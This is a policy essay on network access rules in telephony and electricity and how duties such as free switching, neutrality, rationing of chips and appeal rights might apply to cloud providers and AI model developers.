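The FCC had to decide which parts of their networks telephone companies must share. Section 251 required it to consider whether a newcomer's service would suffer without access to a part. The FCC interpreted this test broadly in 1996, 1999 and 2003, and courts repeatedly objected. In a 1999 case, Justice Stephen Breyer argued that meaningful competition was likely to come from the parts that companies did not share.

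The owner of a network can also obstruct a competitor after agreeing to a lease. In late 1999, competitors in New York complained that Verizon was leaving many of their orders unfilled. According to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), regulators responded with measures under which Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury, owed its competitors $10 million, and had to report its performance daily and weekly. By July 2000, regulators were satisfied enough to end the extra reporting. They could act quickly on the complaints partly because Verizon had already agreed to detailed performance targets, with penalties for missing them.

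The European Union adopted its own leasing rule in 2000, requiring established operators to publish a standard offer for local loops and base their prices on cost. In France the internet provider Free used leased loops to sell broadband for about €30 a month from 2002, and later built its own fibre and mobile networks. Supporters of leasing call this progression the "ladder of investment", because a newcomer can win customers with rented equipment and then use the income to build its own.

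### Open transmission and separated operations

Power plants can compete for customers only if the owners of transmission lines carry their electricity. In the mid-1990s, most American lines belonged to utilities that also owned power plants. In 1996, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 888, which required these utilities to carry other companies' power on published, non-discriminatory terms. The utilities also had to apply the same terms to their own wholesale sales and price power and transmission separately.

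A companion order required utilities to separate the staff who ran the lines from the staff who sold power, and to post available capacity online. Without these rules, a utility's sales staff could learn that a line was about to become available before their competitors did.

The utility still calculated how much capacity was available, and could keep a competitor out by reporting too little. In 1999 FERC concluded that utilities still had opportunities to discriminate, and encouraged them to hand control of their lines to independent regional operators. The largest of these is PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM does not generate and sell power itself, so it has much less reason than a utility to favour one seller.

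### The essential-facilities doctrine

Common carriage, interconnection, leasing and open transmission usually require a regulator with specific powers. The essential-facilities doctrine instead allows a court to order access under general competition law. The doctrine goes back to a 1912 case about a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis. The Supreme Court required the group to admit other railways on equal terms.

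The best-known version of the test comes from a dispute between AT&T, which then had a near-monopoly on telephone service, and MCI, a newcomer that sold long-distance links to businesses. MCI needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers. In 1973 a court ordered AT&T to provide the connections, but an appeals court lifted the order the next year and AT&T immediately disconnected them. An internal AT&T document recommended buying time through "delaying tactics". The Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), a federal appeals-court ruling, lists four things a plaintiff must prove:

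1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly have provided access.

MCI met all four conditions. It could not economically duplicate millions of miles of local wire, and AT&T had shown no legitimate business or technical reason for refusing. MCI had gone to court in 1973, but a jury did not settle the damages until 1985.

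In *Trinko* the Supreme Court greatly weakened the essential-facilities doctrine. A law firm that bought its local telephone service from one of Verizon's competitors had sued over the unfilled orders in New York. The court said that it had never recognised the doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it now. It added that, even if valid, the doctrine served no purpose where a regulator could already compel access. The court also doubted that judges could set prices and terms for competitors or supervise those terms day to day.

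The court distinguished Verizon's conduct from two earlier cases in which the owner lost. In one, a ski company ended a joint ticket it had voluntarily offered with a competitor for years. In the other, a power company that already transmitted electricity for some customers refused to do so for certain towns. Verizon had never sold access to the parts of its network until the 1996 law forced it to. A company that stops selling a product to a competitor is therefore at greater legal risk than one that never sold it, though the court made clear that even suits against companies that stop selling would rarely succeed.

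*Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the court for deferring to monopolists' decisions about whom to deal with. This criticism is strongest in industries without a regulator. A judge there cannot argue that customers already have a remedy, but may still refuse to order access because courts are bad at setting prices.

### What the owner may charge

An owner that has to provide access can still keep competitors out by charging too much, so somebody has to decide what price is fair. One approach is to base it on cost. Long-run incremental cost is what the owner spends to provide access over a period long enough to replace all its equipment, divided by the amount of access it provides. Regulators usually add a share of common costs, such as the head office, which the owner would have anyway:

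Access charge = long-run incremental cost + share of common costs

If a line adds $2.50 a month to the owner's costs and the line's share of common costs is $0.50, the charge is $3. These costs include a normal return on the owner's investment.

The main alternative is the efficient component pricing rule, which Baumol and Sidak, in *Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors*, describe as an application of ordinary cost principles. They count the profit that the owner gives up by supplying a competitor as one of its costs:

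Access charge = cost of access + the owner's lost retail margin

Suppose the owner sells a telephone line to customers for $10 a month. Providing access costs it $3, and billing, marketing and other downstream costs come to $4, leaving a retail margin of $3. Under the rule, it charges a competitor $6 for access, which is the $3 cost of access plus the $3 margin. The owner makes $3 whether it serves the customer itself or sells access to a competitor that does.

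A competitor that pays $6 for access and sells at $10 has $4 left for its own downstream costs, so it can enter only if those costs are no higher than the network owner's. In *Parity Pricing and Its Critics*, Baumol, Ordover and Willig argue that only this kind of pricing is efficient and gives neither side a competitive advantage.

The table compares the rule with a cost-based charge.

| | Charge of $6 | Charge of $3 |
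|---|---|---|
| Owner's profit on each line it leases | $3 | $0 |
| Highest downstream cost at which a competitor can enter, if the retail price stays at $10 | $4 | $7 |
| Lowest retail price a competitor with downstream costs of $4 can offer | $10 | $7 |
| Lowest retail price a competitor with downstream costs of $3 can offer | $9 | $6 |

Economides and White (1996), in *The Inefficiency of the ECPR Yet Again*, object that the rule preserves monopoly distortions and high prices. At a charge of $6, even several very efficient competitors could push the retail price down only to $9, and the owner would keep its $3. At a charge of $3, a single competitor as efficient as the owner could push it down to $7.

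The economists Alfred Kahn and William Taylor accept that the rule gives the work to the most efficient company, but they would allow it only where a regulator limits the owner's profit on access. This condition matters in the example because, if a regulator had already reduced the retail price to $7, the owner would have no margin to lose and both methods would give a charge of $3.

Cost-based pricing can let in less efficient companies. If the network owner charged $3 for access and the retail price was $10, a competitor with downstream costs of $6 could enter even though the owner did the same work for $4. The owner could drive it out by cutting its own retail price below $9, so this waste need not last. Underestimating the cost of access is more serious. If access costs $3.50, the owner loses 50 cents on every line it leases and has little reason to maintain or extend the network. The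 FCC made such losses more likely by basing charges on what an efficient modern network would cost instead of what the owner had spent.

The lost margin is also hard to estimate. Armstrong, Doyle and Vickers, in *The Access Pricing Problem*, point out that it is smaller when the competitor's product differs from the owner's. If half of the competitor's customers would never have bought from the owner, the owner loses an average of $1.50 per line and the charge should be $4.50. To check that figure, a regulator would have to find out what customers would have done without the competitor.

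In New Zealand, the courts had to settle the price of access. In the early 1990s the country's main telephone company, Telecom, wanted to charge a newcomer, Clear, under the efficient component pricing rule. *Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors Rejoinder and Epilogue* recounts that a lower court allowed this, but the Court of Appeal ruled that Telecom could not include its lost monopoly profit. In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, decided in Telecom's favour. New Zealand created a specialist telecommunications regulator in 2001.

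### Queues and priority

A fair price does not help a customer if the network is full. The telegraph rule was first come, first served. When American railways ran short of coal wagons, they divided them among mines in proportion to each mine's capacity. Some railways did not count the wagons that collected fuel for their own locomotives towards a mine's share, so a mine that sold them coal got more wagons than it was due. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld an order to count those wagons. A rationing rule therefore has to cover the network owner's own use as well as its customers' use.

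Connecting a data centre to the grid is more complicated because one customer's request affects what the next has to pay. Suppose a line has 300 megawatts to spare and two data centres each want 200. The first can connect at once, but the second has to wait for an upgrade and perhaps pay for it. If the first then withdraws, the second may no longer need the upgrade, and the grid operator has to study the second request again. With dozens of projects in the queue, one withdrawal can lead to many new studies.

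When a place in the queue costs little, developers have reason to apply at several sites and choose one later. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2023) found that only about a fifth of the power projects that applied to connect to American grids between 2000 and 2017 were running by the end of 2022. In 2023 FERC changed the rule for power plants from first come, first served to first ready, first served. Operators now study projects in groups, and developers must pay larger deposits and show that they control a site. Deposits discourage speculation, but rich companies can pay them more easily, as in the market for rented chips.

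Data centres have created a similar problem among the grid's customers. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them, according to *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) reports that in August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre in the main grid's connection process before any more could go ahead.

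A grid operator can also connect some customers early if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. This makes better use of existing lines, since most have spare capacity for much of the year. This arrangement suits a data centre that can pause its work or run its own generators, but not one that needs constant power from the grid.

### Where FERC's proceeding on large loads stands

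In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) explains that the proposal generally covered loads above 20 megawatts and called for "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connections. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their existing rules or change them. They had to address five matters:

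- how they process and study applications
- how they stop the costs of large users from falling on other customers
- how they treat data centres that share a site with a power plant
- what service they offer to customers that can reduce their demand
- how they study power plants that serve large users nearby

FERC did not issue a general rule because it considered the usual rule-making process too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). The choice left gaps in areas without a regional operator, including most of the Southeast, where Bracewell (2026) notes that FERC took no action.

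FERC has also rejected a PJM plan to cut supply first to large users that did not bring matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that in October FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory. Operators may offer customers a faster connection in return for flexibility, but they need a good reason to impose worse terms on one group.

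All six operators had filed new proposals by December 1, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). FERC had not yet decided on them, and the public comment periods were still open. The proposals all emphasize deposits, flexible service and protecting other customers from costs, but their details differ considerably.

PJM proposes to study large loads and new power plants together in a 12-month process. Customers could connect sooner if they agreed to limit their use when necessary and showed that they could do so within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after one failure and end it after a second. These penalties are clear and easy to apply because a meter records whether the customer complied.

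The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, would limit how much its other customers pay towards an upgrade. The limit is $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower. If a 100-megawatt data centre needed a $60 million upgrade, the $25 million limit would apply, because $500,000 per megawatt would come to $50 million. The data centre would pay the remaining $35 million. New England's grid operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply.

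None of this will shorten the wait soon. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027, and expects to accept the first applications under the faster process in late November 2027. Even on that schedule, those applicants will not finish a 12-month process until late 2028.

### Whether leasing reduced investment

Nuechterlein and Shelanski argue that compulsory leasing of telephone networks in the United States cost a great deal and achieved very little. It led to about a decade of legal disputes and gave both sides less reason to build, because owners would have to share what they built and newcomers could rent instead. Meanwhile, mobile and cable companies built their own networks and took the customers. The share of American households with a landline fell from nearly 100% in 1996 to about 25%.

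This is persuasive about where lasting competition came from. It doesn't establish that leasing was useless in the meantime, because some customers may have paid less until mobile and cable services were good enough to replace a landline. The cable companies also had an advantage that most newcomers lack, since they already had wires into millions of homes for television. But companies that relied on leasing were certainly vulnerable. The FCC ended the most generous form of it after a court defeat in 2004, and the Bell companies' successors bought AT&T and MCI, two of the largest users, soon afterwards. (AT&T had lost its own local networks when the government broke it up in 1984.)

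European evidence is divided. Grajek and Röller, in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 countries over ten years and found that stricter access rules reduced investment by individual companies and by the industry as a whole. They also found that regulators tended to require more access after an established company had invested more, which gives a company that expects this good reason to build less.

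Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven found in *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015) that competitors leasing local loops in the United Kingdom increased the number of broadband connections in the early years but not later, when most interested households already had one. But these competitors continued to improve the quality of service by installing better equipment at their end of the wires. Competition from cable increased both the number of connections and their quality.

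The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a country can invest less in total and still get better broadband over its existing copper wires. Leasing was most useful when the newcomer added something of its own, as Free did in France and British companies did in their exchanges. The American option to rent almost the entire service gave newcomers much less room to improve it.

### What open transmission achieved

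Independent grid operators have a better record. Steve Cicala, in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (2022), compared US areas that adopted wholesale power markets at different times between 1999 and 2012. Markets reduced generation costs by about 5%. Areas traded around 25% more power with each other, and expensive plants ran less often when cheaper ones were available.

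Cicala measured the effect of markets that choose which plants run, not of Order 888 alone. Open access to transmission lines made those markets possible, but the independent operators also had to match supply and demand across whole regions. Lower generating costs may not lead to lower bills, because power plant owners may keep the savings.

Access rules also did not stop sellers from exploiting shortages. In 2000 and 2001, wholesale electricity prices in California rose to many times their usual level and the state had blackouts. Drought and badly designed market rules contributed, but some generating companies also withheld power to raise the price. They had access to the lines, and their market power came from owning plants that California could not do without.

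### When access rules work

How well access rules work depends partly on how long the bottleneck lasts. Regulators took years to define, price and defend in court the right to lease copper loops, and by then customers were moving to mobile and cable. High-voltage lines have changed much more slowly, so FERC has had three decades to correct the weaknesses of Order 888. A regulator that expects a bottleneck to disappear within a few years may do better to protect the companies trying to get around it.

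Access rules are also easier to write when the product is standard. A megawatt-hour from one plant can replace one from another at the same place and time, and a telephone call needs only a few agreed technical standards. The parts of a local telephone network were much less uniform. The Bell companies had not sold many of these parts separately before 1996, so regulators had to define each one, calculate its cost and decide how it should connect to a competitor's equipment.

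The regulator must also be able to measure quality, because an owner that cannot refuse a competitor may still give it slow or unreliable service. New York's regulators could count the orders that Verizon failed to fill, and a grid operator can read a meter. It would have been much harder to prove that Verizon's engineers gave competitors less helpful advice.

Even good measurements are of little use if the regulator cannot tell whether the network owner favours its own retail business. Favouritism is easiest to detect when that business has to order the same service, through the same system and on the same terms, as its competitors. In 2006 BT, Britain's main telephone company, put its local network into a separate division called Openreach, which had to treat BT's retail business and its competitors equally. Competitors leased about 200,000 loops at the end of 2005 and more than 5 million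 three years later, though lower prices also contributed to the increase.

*Essential Facilities*, a law article, adds that forced sharing is most likely to be useful when many competitors use the facility, it has spare capacity, and applicants want the same terms as its owner. If there is no spare capacity, every new user displaces another, so a regulator that grants access must also decide who loses it.

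## Applying network access rules to compute and models

Regulators already apply some of these rules to cloud computing. EU law gives customers the right to switch providers, and UK and EU authorities have spent much of 2026 deciding what more to require of Amazon and Microsoft. Rules for AI models are so far only proposals, including a draft US law that would require developers to treat similar customers alike.

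### The right to leave a cloud provider

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a right similar to telephone number portability. Since September 12, 2025, cloud providers have had to let their EU customers move to another provider or to their own machines. NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026) explains that this covers rented infrastructure, platforms for building software and finished software sold over the internet, wherever the provider has its headquarters. Providers can require at most two months' notice, and then normally have 30 days to complete the move.

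In the EU, cloud providers can charge customers for the direct costs of switching to another provider until January 12, 2027, when a ban on these charges begins. According to *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026), the ban will include egress fees, which providers charge for transferring data out of their systems. At 5 cents per gigabyte, for example, a start-up would now pay $25,000 to move 500 terabytes of training data to a new provider, but from January the move will be free. If the start-up instead keeps its data with the first provider and regularly sends copies to a second one with cheaper chips, the first can still charge for the transfers, but only to recover its costs.

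A customer that leaves early may also owe a termination penalty. Proposed amendments would confirm that providers can charge these penalties in fixed-term contracts, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. They would also exempt some older contracts from the switching duties, but not contracts for basic infrastructure. The EU was still negotiating the changes in mid-2026. OVHcloud, a French provider that hopes to win customers from the hyperscalers, warns in TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* that the remaining obstacles to switching are mainly technical. Data may be in a format that only one provider uses, and staff may know only one provider's tools.

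The Data Act does less for customers who rent AI chips, since most of the money goes into contracts of a year or more. A start-up that has committed to paying for 1,000 chips for three years gains little from a free exit in the first year. It is also unclear which AI services the law covers. Even if it covers access to a closed model, a start-up that leaves could take its own data but not the model. The law also does not require providers to accept or keep a customer. Windsurf, for example, wanted to keep its access to Claude but lost most of it in 2025.

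### Britain's voluntary approach

In July 2025, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the cloud infrastructure market, and less than 1% of customers changed provider each year. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google more for some of its software than it charged some customers of its own cloud. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above those in a competitive market, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

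The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board chose a voluntary approach instead. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 31, 2026), the companies offered to drop egress fees for customers who switch, reduce them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and Google's. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a debate about whether this was enough.

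The voluntary approach was quick. The companies announced these steps eight months after the investigation ended, while the CMA would have needed about nine months to make a formal designation before it could impose any rule. But the voluntary approach depended on what the companies were willing to give up. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's software prices, which probably matter more to Microsoft's profits than egress fees do.

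In May the CMA therefore opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, and in October it proposed to give that business strategic market status. The CMA has finished consulting and must decide by February 13, 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that designation would also let the CMA act on what Microsoft charges for using its software in competitors' clouds.

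The CMA reported in October that both companies had stopped charging departing cloud customers for data transfers. They had also agreed to work on the systems that control which people and programs can use a customer's account, because these are hard to move between clouds. The CMA will publish another update in spring 2027 and may still open a full cloud investigation.

### The EU's gatekeeper cases

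The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. On June 25, 2026, the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it provisionally considered their cloud services to be gatekeepers. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* notes that neither service met the law's numerical thresholds. The Commission relied instead on the services' size and investment, and on how hard it is for customers to leave them. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts Amazon's share of the European market at 30% and Microsoft's at 25%.

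The Commission also said that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud provider. Less than a year earlier, the CMA had found that AI played a limited role in that choice. The CMA had expected AI to become more important, and the Commission's finding suggests that this happened quickly, although the two authorities studied somewhat different markets.

The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reported that the Commission planned to designate both services as gatekeepers in November but that the date could slip. The decision was still pending on November 30, when CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited two people who expected it within weeks and said it would include unspecified new conditions. The companies would then have six months to comply. Maruccia's *European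 Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* reports that breaking the rules can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

For AI, the most relevant gatekeeper duty is the limit on self-preferencing (favouring one's own products). Amazon sells its own models in the same cloud as other developers' models, so it might have to treat the two more equally. But it would not have to rent chips to everyone who asked. The act's list of covered services includes cloud computing but does not name AI models, so a developer that sells access to its models directly, as Anthropic does, may fall outside the act.

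### Proposals for separation and neutrality

The American proposals go further. In 2024 Narechania and Sitaraman argued for applying a set of antimonopoly tools to AI, including industrial policy, public options, and the separation and equal-treatment rules used in network industries. They worried about high prices, poor service, favouritism and weaker innovation among companies that build on the models.

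*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) turns some of these ideas into draft legislation. The legislation would separate cloud companies from businesses that create conflicts of interest, require neutral treatment of customers and make it easier to move data between clouds. It would also classify the cloud as critical infrastructure, keep foreign adversaries from controlling American providers and require providers to check who their customers are.

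Separation removes the owner's reason to discriminate, so a regulator does not have to detect discrimination. Congress took this approach in 1906 when it barred railways from carrying most of their own goods. The hyperscalers' parent companies supply, compete with and invest in the same cloud customers. Strict separation might force Google to choose between renting out its cloud and developing Gemini. It might also have stopped Amazon and Google from financing Anthropic, which would have left OpenAI with one fewer strong competitor. Separation is hard to reverse, so it requires better evidence of harm than a neutrality rule does.

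Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule for models, with a draft statute based on American telephone law. The statute would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in prices, speed, rate limits, reliability and access to new versions. Developers could still sell faster service at a higher price, provided that the tiers were not a way to discriminate.

The draft covers customers that the developer owns, has invested in or takes investment from. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Under the rule, OpenAI could not give Harvey better service than it gives a similar legal start-up. A developer could not favour these affiliates when computing capacity is short. It also could not charge a customer for switching to another model, or use confidential information from a customer's application to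 compete with it. Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service and setting priorities.

Parts of the draft are too broad. It sets no minimum company size, and its definition of a foundation model would cover almost any machine-learning system that turns inputs into outputs. A small company that sells a spam filter could have the same duties as OpenAI. The draft also bans bundling a model with any product "not required" to provide it, a ban that might cover an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. A revenue threshold and a narrower ban on bundling would fix these problems.

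### The neutrality rule applied to Windsurf

Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy the start-up. They are probably right, but the draft leaves several questions open.

A regulator would first have to identify "similarly situated" customers, a term the draft does not define. Cursor is the obvious comparison, since it also sold a coding tool that relied on Claude. Anthropic could reply that OpenAI was not about to buy Cursor. If that meant the two customers were not similarly situated, the rule would not cover the kind of case it was written for. A better test would compare how much the customers buy, for what kind of work and for how long, and would treat a change of owner as a possible defence.

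On this test, if Cursor kept its capacity while Windsurf lost nearly all of its own, Anthropic would have to justify the difference. Comparing Windsurf with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, is harder. Ramzanali and Rajan want the rule to cover a developer's own uses of its model, but their draft refers to customers and persons that the developer owns. Claude Code is a product made by another team in the same company, so it fits neither category. The statute could solve this by counting a developer's own applications as customers and requiring the teams that run them to order capacity on the same terms as other customers, as BT's retail business had to do with Openreach.

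Anthropic's first defence would be that it was short of compute. A spokesperson said at the time that the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". The draft has no exception for shortages, but Anthropic could have complied by cutting everyone's supply by the same proportion. If it had a fifth less capacity than it needed, Windsurf, Cursor and Claude Code would each have lost about a fifth. The shortage might justify a cut of that size, but not cutting off nearly all of one customer's supply.

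Anthropic's second defence would be that OpenAI might use Windsurf's access to study or copy Claude. This is a reasonable concern once a competitor owns the customer. In June 2025, though, neither company had announced a deal, and Anthropic could have asked for contractual protections first. OpenAI reached such an agreement with SpaceX in December 2026, after first planning to remove its models from Cursor. A regulator might therefore allow a refusal after a takeover if the two sides could not agree on safeguards, but it should not allow one based on press reports.

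A good case would have been of little use to Windsurf without a quick remedy. Its paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model about six weeks after the cut. The draft does not specify who would enforce the rule, but it suggests the Federal Trade Commission or the FCC and says that states and private parties could also sue. MCI filed its antitrust suit against AT&T in 1974, and a jury did not settle the damages until 1985. Windsurf needed an order within days to keep the service running at the old price while the enforcer examined the dispute. Anthropic would still have received its fees, so its main loss from a mistaken order would have been the chance to use that compute elsewhere.

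A minimum notice period would have been even simpler. If Anthropic had been required to give 60 days' notice, and had given it in early June, Windsurf would have kept its access until early August. OpenAI's planned takeover of Windsurf collapsed in July, so Anthropic would have had no reason left to cut access, and nobody would have had to decide whether Windsurf and Cursor were similarly situated.

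### A duty to rent out chips

A general duty to serve works badly for compute during a shortage because it does not specify whom the provider must serve when every chip is taken, so the law also needs a rationing rule.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 free chips for 65 days and requests for 2,000, including the university group's request for 64. If every customer gets half of what it requested, the group gets 32 chips, too few to fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, which needs at least 41. If the provider serves customers in order, a large developer that applied a day earlier could take all 1,000. An auction favours whoever has the most money. If customers take turns, the group can have all 64 chips for half the time, but a large training run has to stop while others use the chips.

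Customers would also respond to the rule by inflating their requests, asking for twice as much if they expected to receive half. Lightning AI's orders for ten times its stock of chips show how unreliable requests already are. American railways avoided this problem by dividing scarce coal wagons according to each mine's capacity. A provider could similarly divide chips according to past use, but that would favour existing customers over newcomers.

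A reserved share for small, short contracts would be easier to run. If SpaceX set aside 5% of the roughly 220,000 chips in its Colossus 1 data centre, those 11,000 chips could provide 96 million GPU-hours a year, enough for more than 900 projects the size of the university group's. SpaceX could rent out the rest as it liked. Large customers would have fewer chips to rent and lenders would have less guaranteed income, so the owner should probably be able to charge more per hour for the reserved chips. The group might accept a higher price if it could get 64 chips when it needed them.

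Compute meets some of the other conditions for a successful access rule. An H100-hour is a fairly standard product if the contract also specifies the network speed, and a customer can check how many chips it received and how often those chips failed. A regulator could require providers to record their queues, and could inspect the records for favouritism. This would give it a better chance of catching a cloud company that put its own partner ahead of a start-up, which the Federal Trade Commission discovered only through a special inquiry.

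The shortage may not last long enough to justify a duty to serve. Rents for small blocks of the newest chips were falling in November 2026, and a rule proposed at the height of the shortage could take effect when providers were already looking for customers. Switching cloud providers has been difficult for much longer, as the CMA's switching rate of less than 1% a year suggests. Free switching and an honestly run queue would remain useful even if chips became plentiful.

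### Equal access to a changing model

Regulators took years to define the parts of a telephone network that companies had to share, and AI models are replaced sooner than that. An access rule should therefore cover whatever versions a developer currently offers to similar customers. The draft by Ramzanali and Rajan does this by banning discrimination in the availability of new versions.

A model's quality is harder to check than that of an electricity supply. A developer could use less computing for each of a competitor's requests, giving the competitor's customers slightly worse answers. A regulator could check for this by sending the same tasks through the competitor's account and an ordinary one. If the ordinary account solved 70% of tasks and the competitor's solved 65%, a test with about 1,400 tasks on each account would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a dollar per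 task, the test would cost less than $3,000. The developer might recognise the test, and the regulator could not tell from the result whether the cause was favouritism or something else, such as a safety filter. But a detected difference would give the regulator a good reason to ask for the developer's records.

Interconnection, one of the more successful telephone rules, has no direct equivalent for models. Claude users do not need to reach ChatGPT users, so connecting the two services would not remove the larger one's advantage. A start-up benefits more from being able to change models without rebuilding its product.

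Compatible interfaces already make switching models easier. Many companies that host models accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so the start-up may be able to send requests to another model by changing little more than an address and a key, though it still has to test its product again. If it has paid to fine-tune a closed model, the developer keeps the altered weights, so the start-up has to repeat the training on another model. A switching rule could at least require developers to let customers export their training examples, request logs and settings in a common format.

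Rationing is a problem for models too. Weights can serve any number of customers in principle, but each answer from a closed model takes time on the developer's chips. A duty to provide Claude to everyone would in practice be a duty to share Anthropic's compute. That duty would be easier to obey than one to rent out whole clusters, since Anthropic can divide inference into small requests and reduce every customer's rate limit by the same percentage.

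### The case for waiting

Nuechterlein and Shelanski's criticism of compulsory telephone leasing also applies to AI. A company has less reason to build something if it has to share it. This problem could be worse for models, because a model may be out of date within a year and its developer has to recover the training cost quickly.

A neutrality rule threatens investment less than telephone leasing rules did because the developer can still set its own price. The leasing rules fixed the owner's price, sometimes below what the owner had spent. But a neutrality rule could still raise prices for some users. Claude Code's heaviest users could get more than $1,000 worth of Claude usage for $200 a month. If Anthropic had to offer outside tools the same deal, it might end its flat-rate plans, and Claude Code's users would pay more without anyone else paying less.

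In a 2025 report for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, Meyers and Bourreau cite frequent innovation as a reason not to assume that AI markets will consolidate. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that market leaders can still do harm even if they are often replaced. In what they call a "serial monopoly", each leader has monopoly power for a few months and can use it to gain a lasting advantage elsewhere, such as in applications.

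The coding tool cases partly support both sides. Cursor could cope with the planned loss of OpenAI's models because they handled only about 5% of its traffic. Windsurf relied much more on Claude and lost frustrated users even though it could offer Gemini. Competition between developers protected Cursor, which had prepared to switch, and this is a reason to make switching easier before imposing a broad duty to serve. Competition gives less protection to a company that wants to build a rival model, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers to use their models for that.

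Amazon argues that the Digital Markets Act could make Europe less competitive and that the Data Act already deals with connections between clouds. The two laws overlap somewhat, but the Data Act does not stop a provider from favouring its own products. Microsoft objects that the Commission is ignoring Google's growing power. This objection is reasonable, because rules that apply only to Amazon and Microsoft may help Google, though Google is still the smallest of the three large competitors.

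A detailed rule based on the CMA's 2025 evidence on AI might have needed revision by June 2026, when the Commission reached a different view. But if regulators wait until the market settles, customers may by then be unable to switch providers. It makes sense to begin with rules that would do little damage if competition turned out to be strong, such as free switching, minimum notice and written reasons for a refusal. Regulators can hold back price controls and forced separation until there is evidence that the initial rules have failed.

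### Refusing dangerous users

Any duty to serve needs an exception for criminals, but a network owner can use safety as an excuse to restrict legitimate uses. For decades AT&T forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to their telephones, saying it might harm the network. It objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. The FCC rejected the general ban in 1968. In the 1970s it published technical standards and let customers connect any device that met them. AI access is harder to regulate this way because a laboratory cannot test a customer's intentions.

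The draft neutrality law would let developers refuse companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on certain government lists. Outsiders can check most of these cases. The draft also says that nothing in the law requires a developer to "protect against" malicious or illegal activity, but Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean that the law should not prevent a developer from doing so. If Congress corrected this error by allowing any refusal "for security", a developer could describe almost any competitor as a risk.

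One solution is to set different duties for different models. A developer would have to sell an ordinary model with safeguards to any customer that paid, unless a law forbade the sale or the developer had evidence that the customer had abused the service. It could turn away some applicants for a less restricted model such as Mythos, but would have to judge all applicants by the same criteria. Anthropic could then refuse a stranger who wanted help with hacking, but could not cite the dangers of hacking to deny Windsurf an ordinary coding model. The same approach would work for rented chips, and Ramzanali similarly combines neutrality with identity checks on cloud customers.

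Publishing criteria is the easiest way to guard against a false security claim. Published criteria would help the hospital security team prepare its application and make it harder for a developer to invent a reason afterwards. However, an outsider cannot tell from the criteria whether the developer applied them honestly, and the developer can change them, as Anthropic did in its cybersecurity programme.

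An independent reviewer could see the confidential evidence and look for patterns. Suppose a developer refused 40 of 100 applicants that competed with it (40%) and 90 of 900 others (10%). The difference would not prove favouritism, since the competitors might have had weaker applications, but it would justify examining the individual files. Such a review works best after many decisions, and an annual audit would be too slow to help a start-up that has just lost its service.

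An appeal can help that start-up if it is fast and someone outside the developer decides it. Existing customers of an ordinary model should normally keep their access during the appeal unless the developer shows an immediate danger, because ten more days of Claude for a legitimate coding company would do little harm. New applicants for a less restricted model should wait without access, because a criminal might need only a few hours with an unfiltered model to do harm. Reapplying to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is no substitute for an appeal, because Anthropic also makes the new decision.

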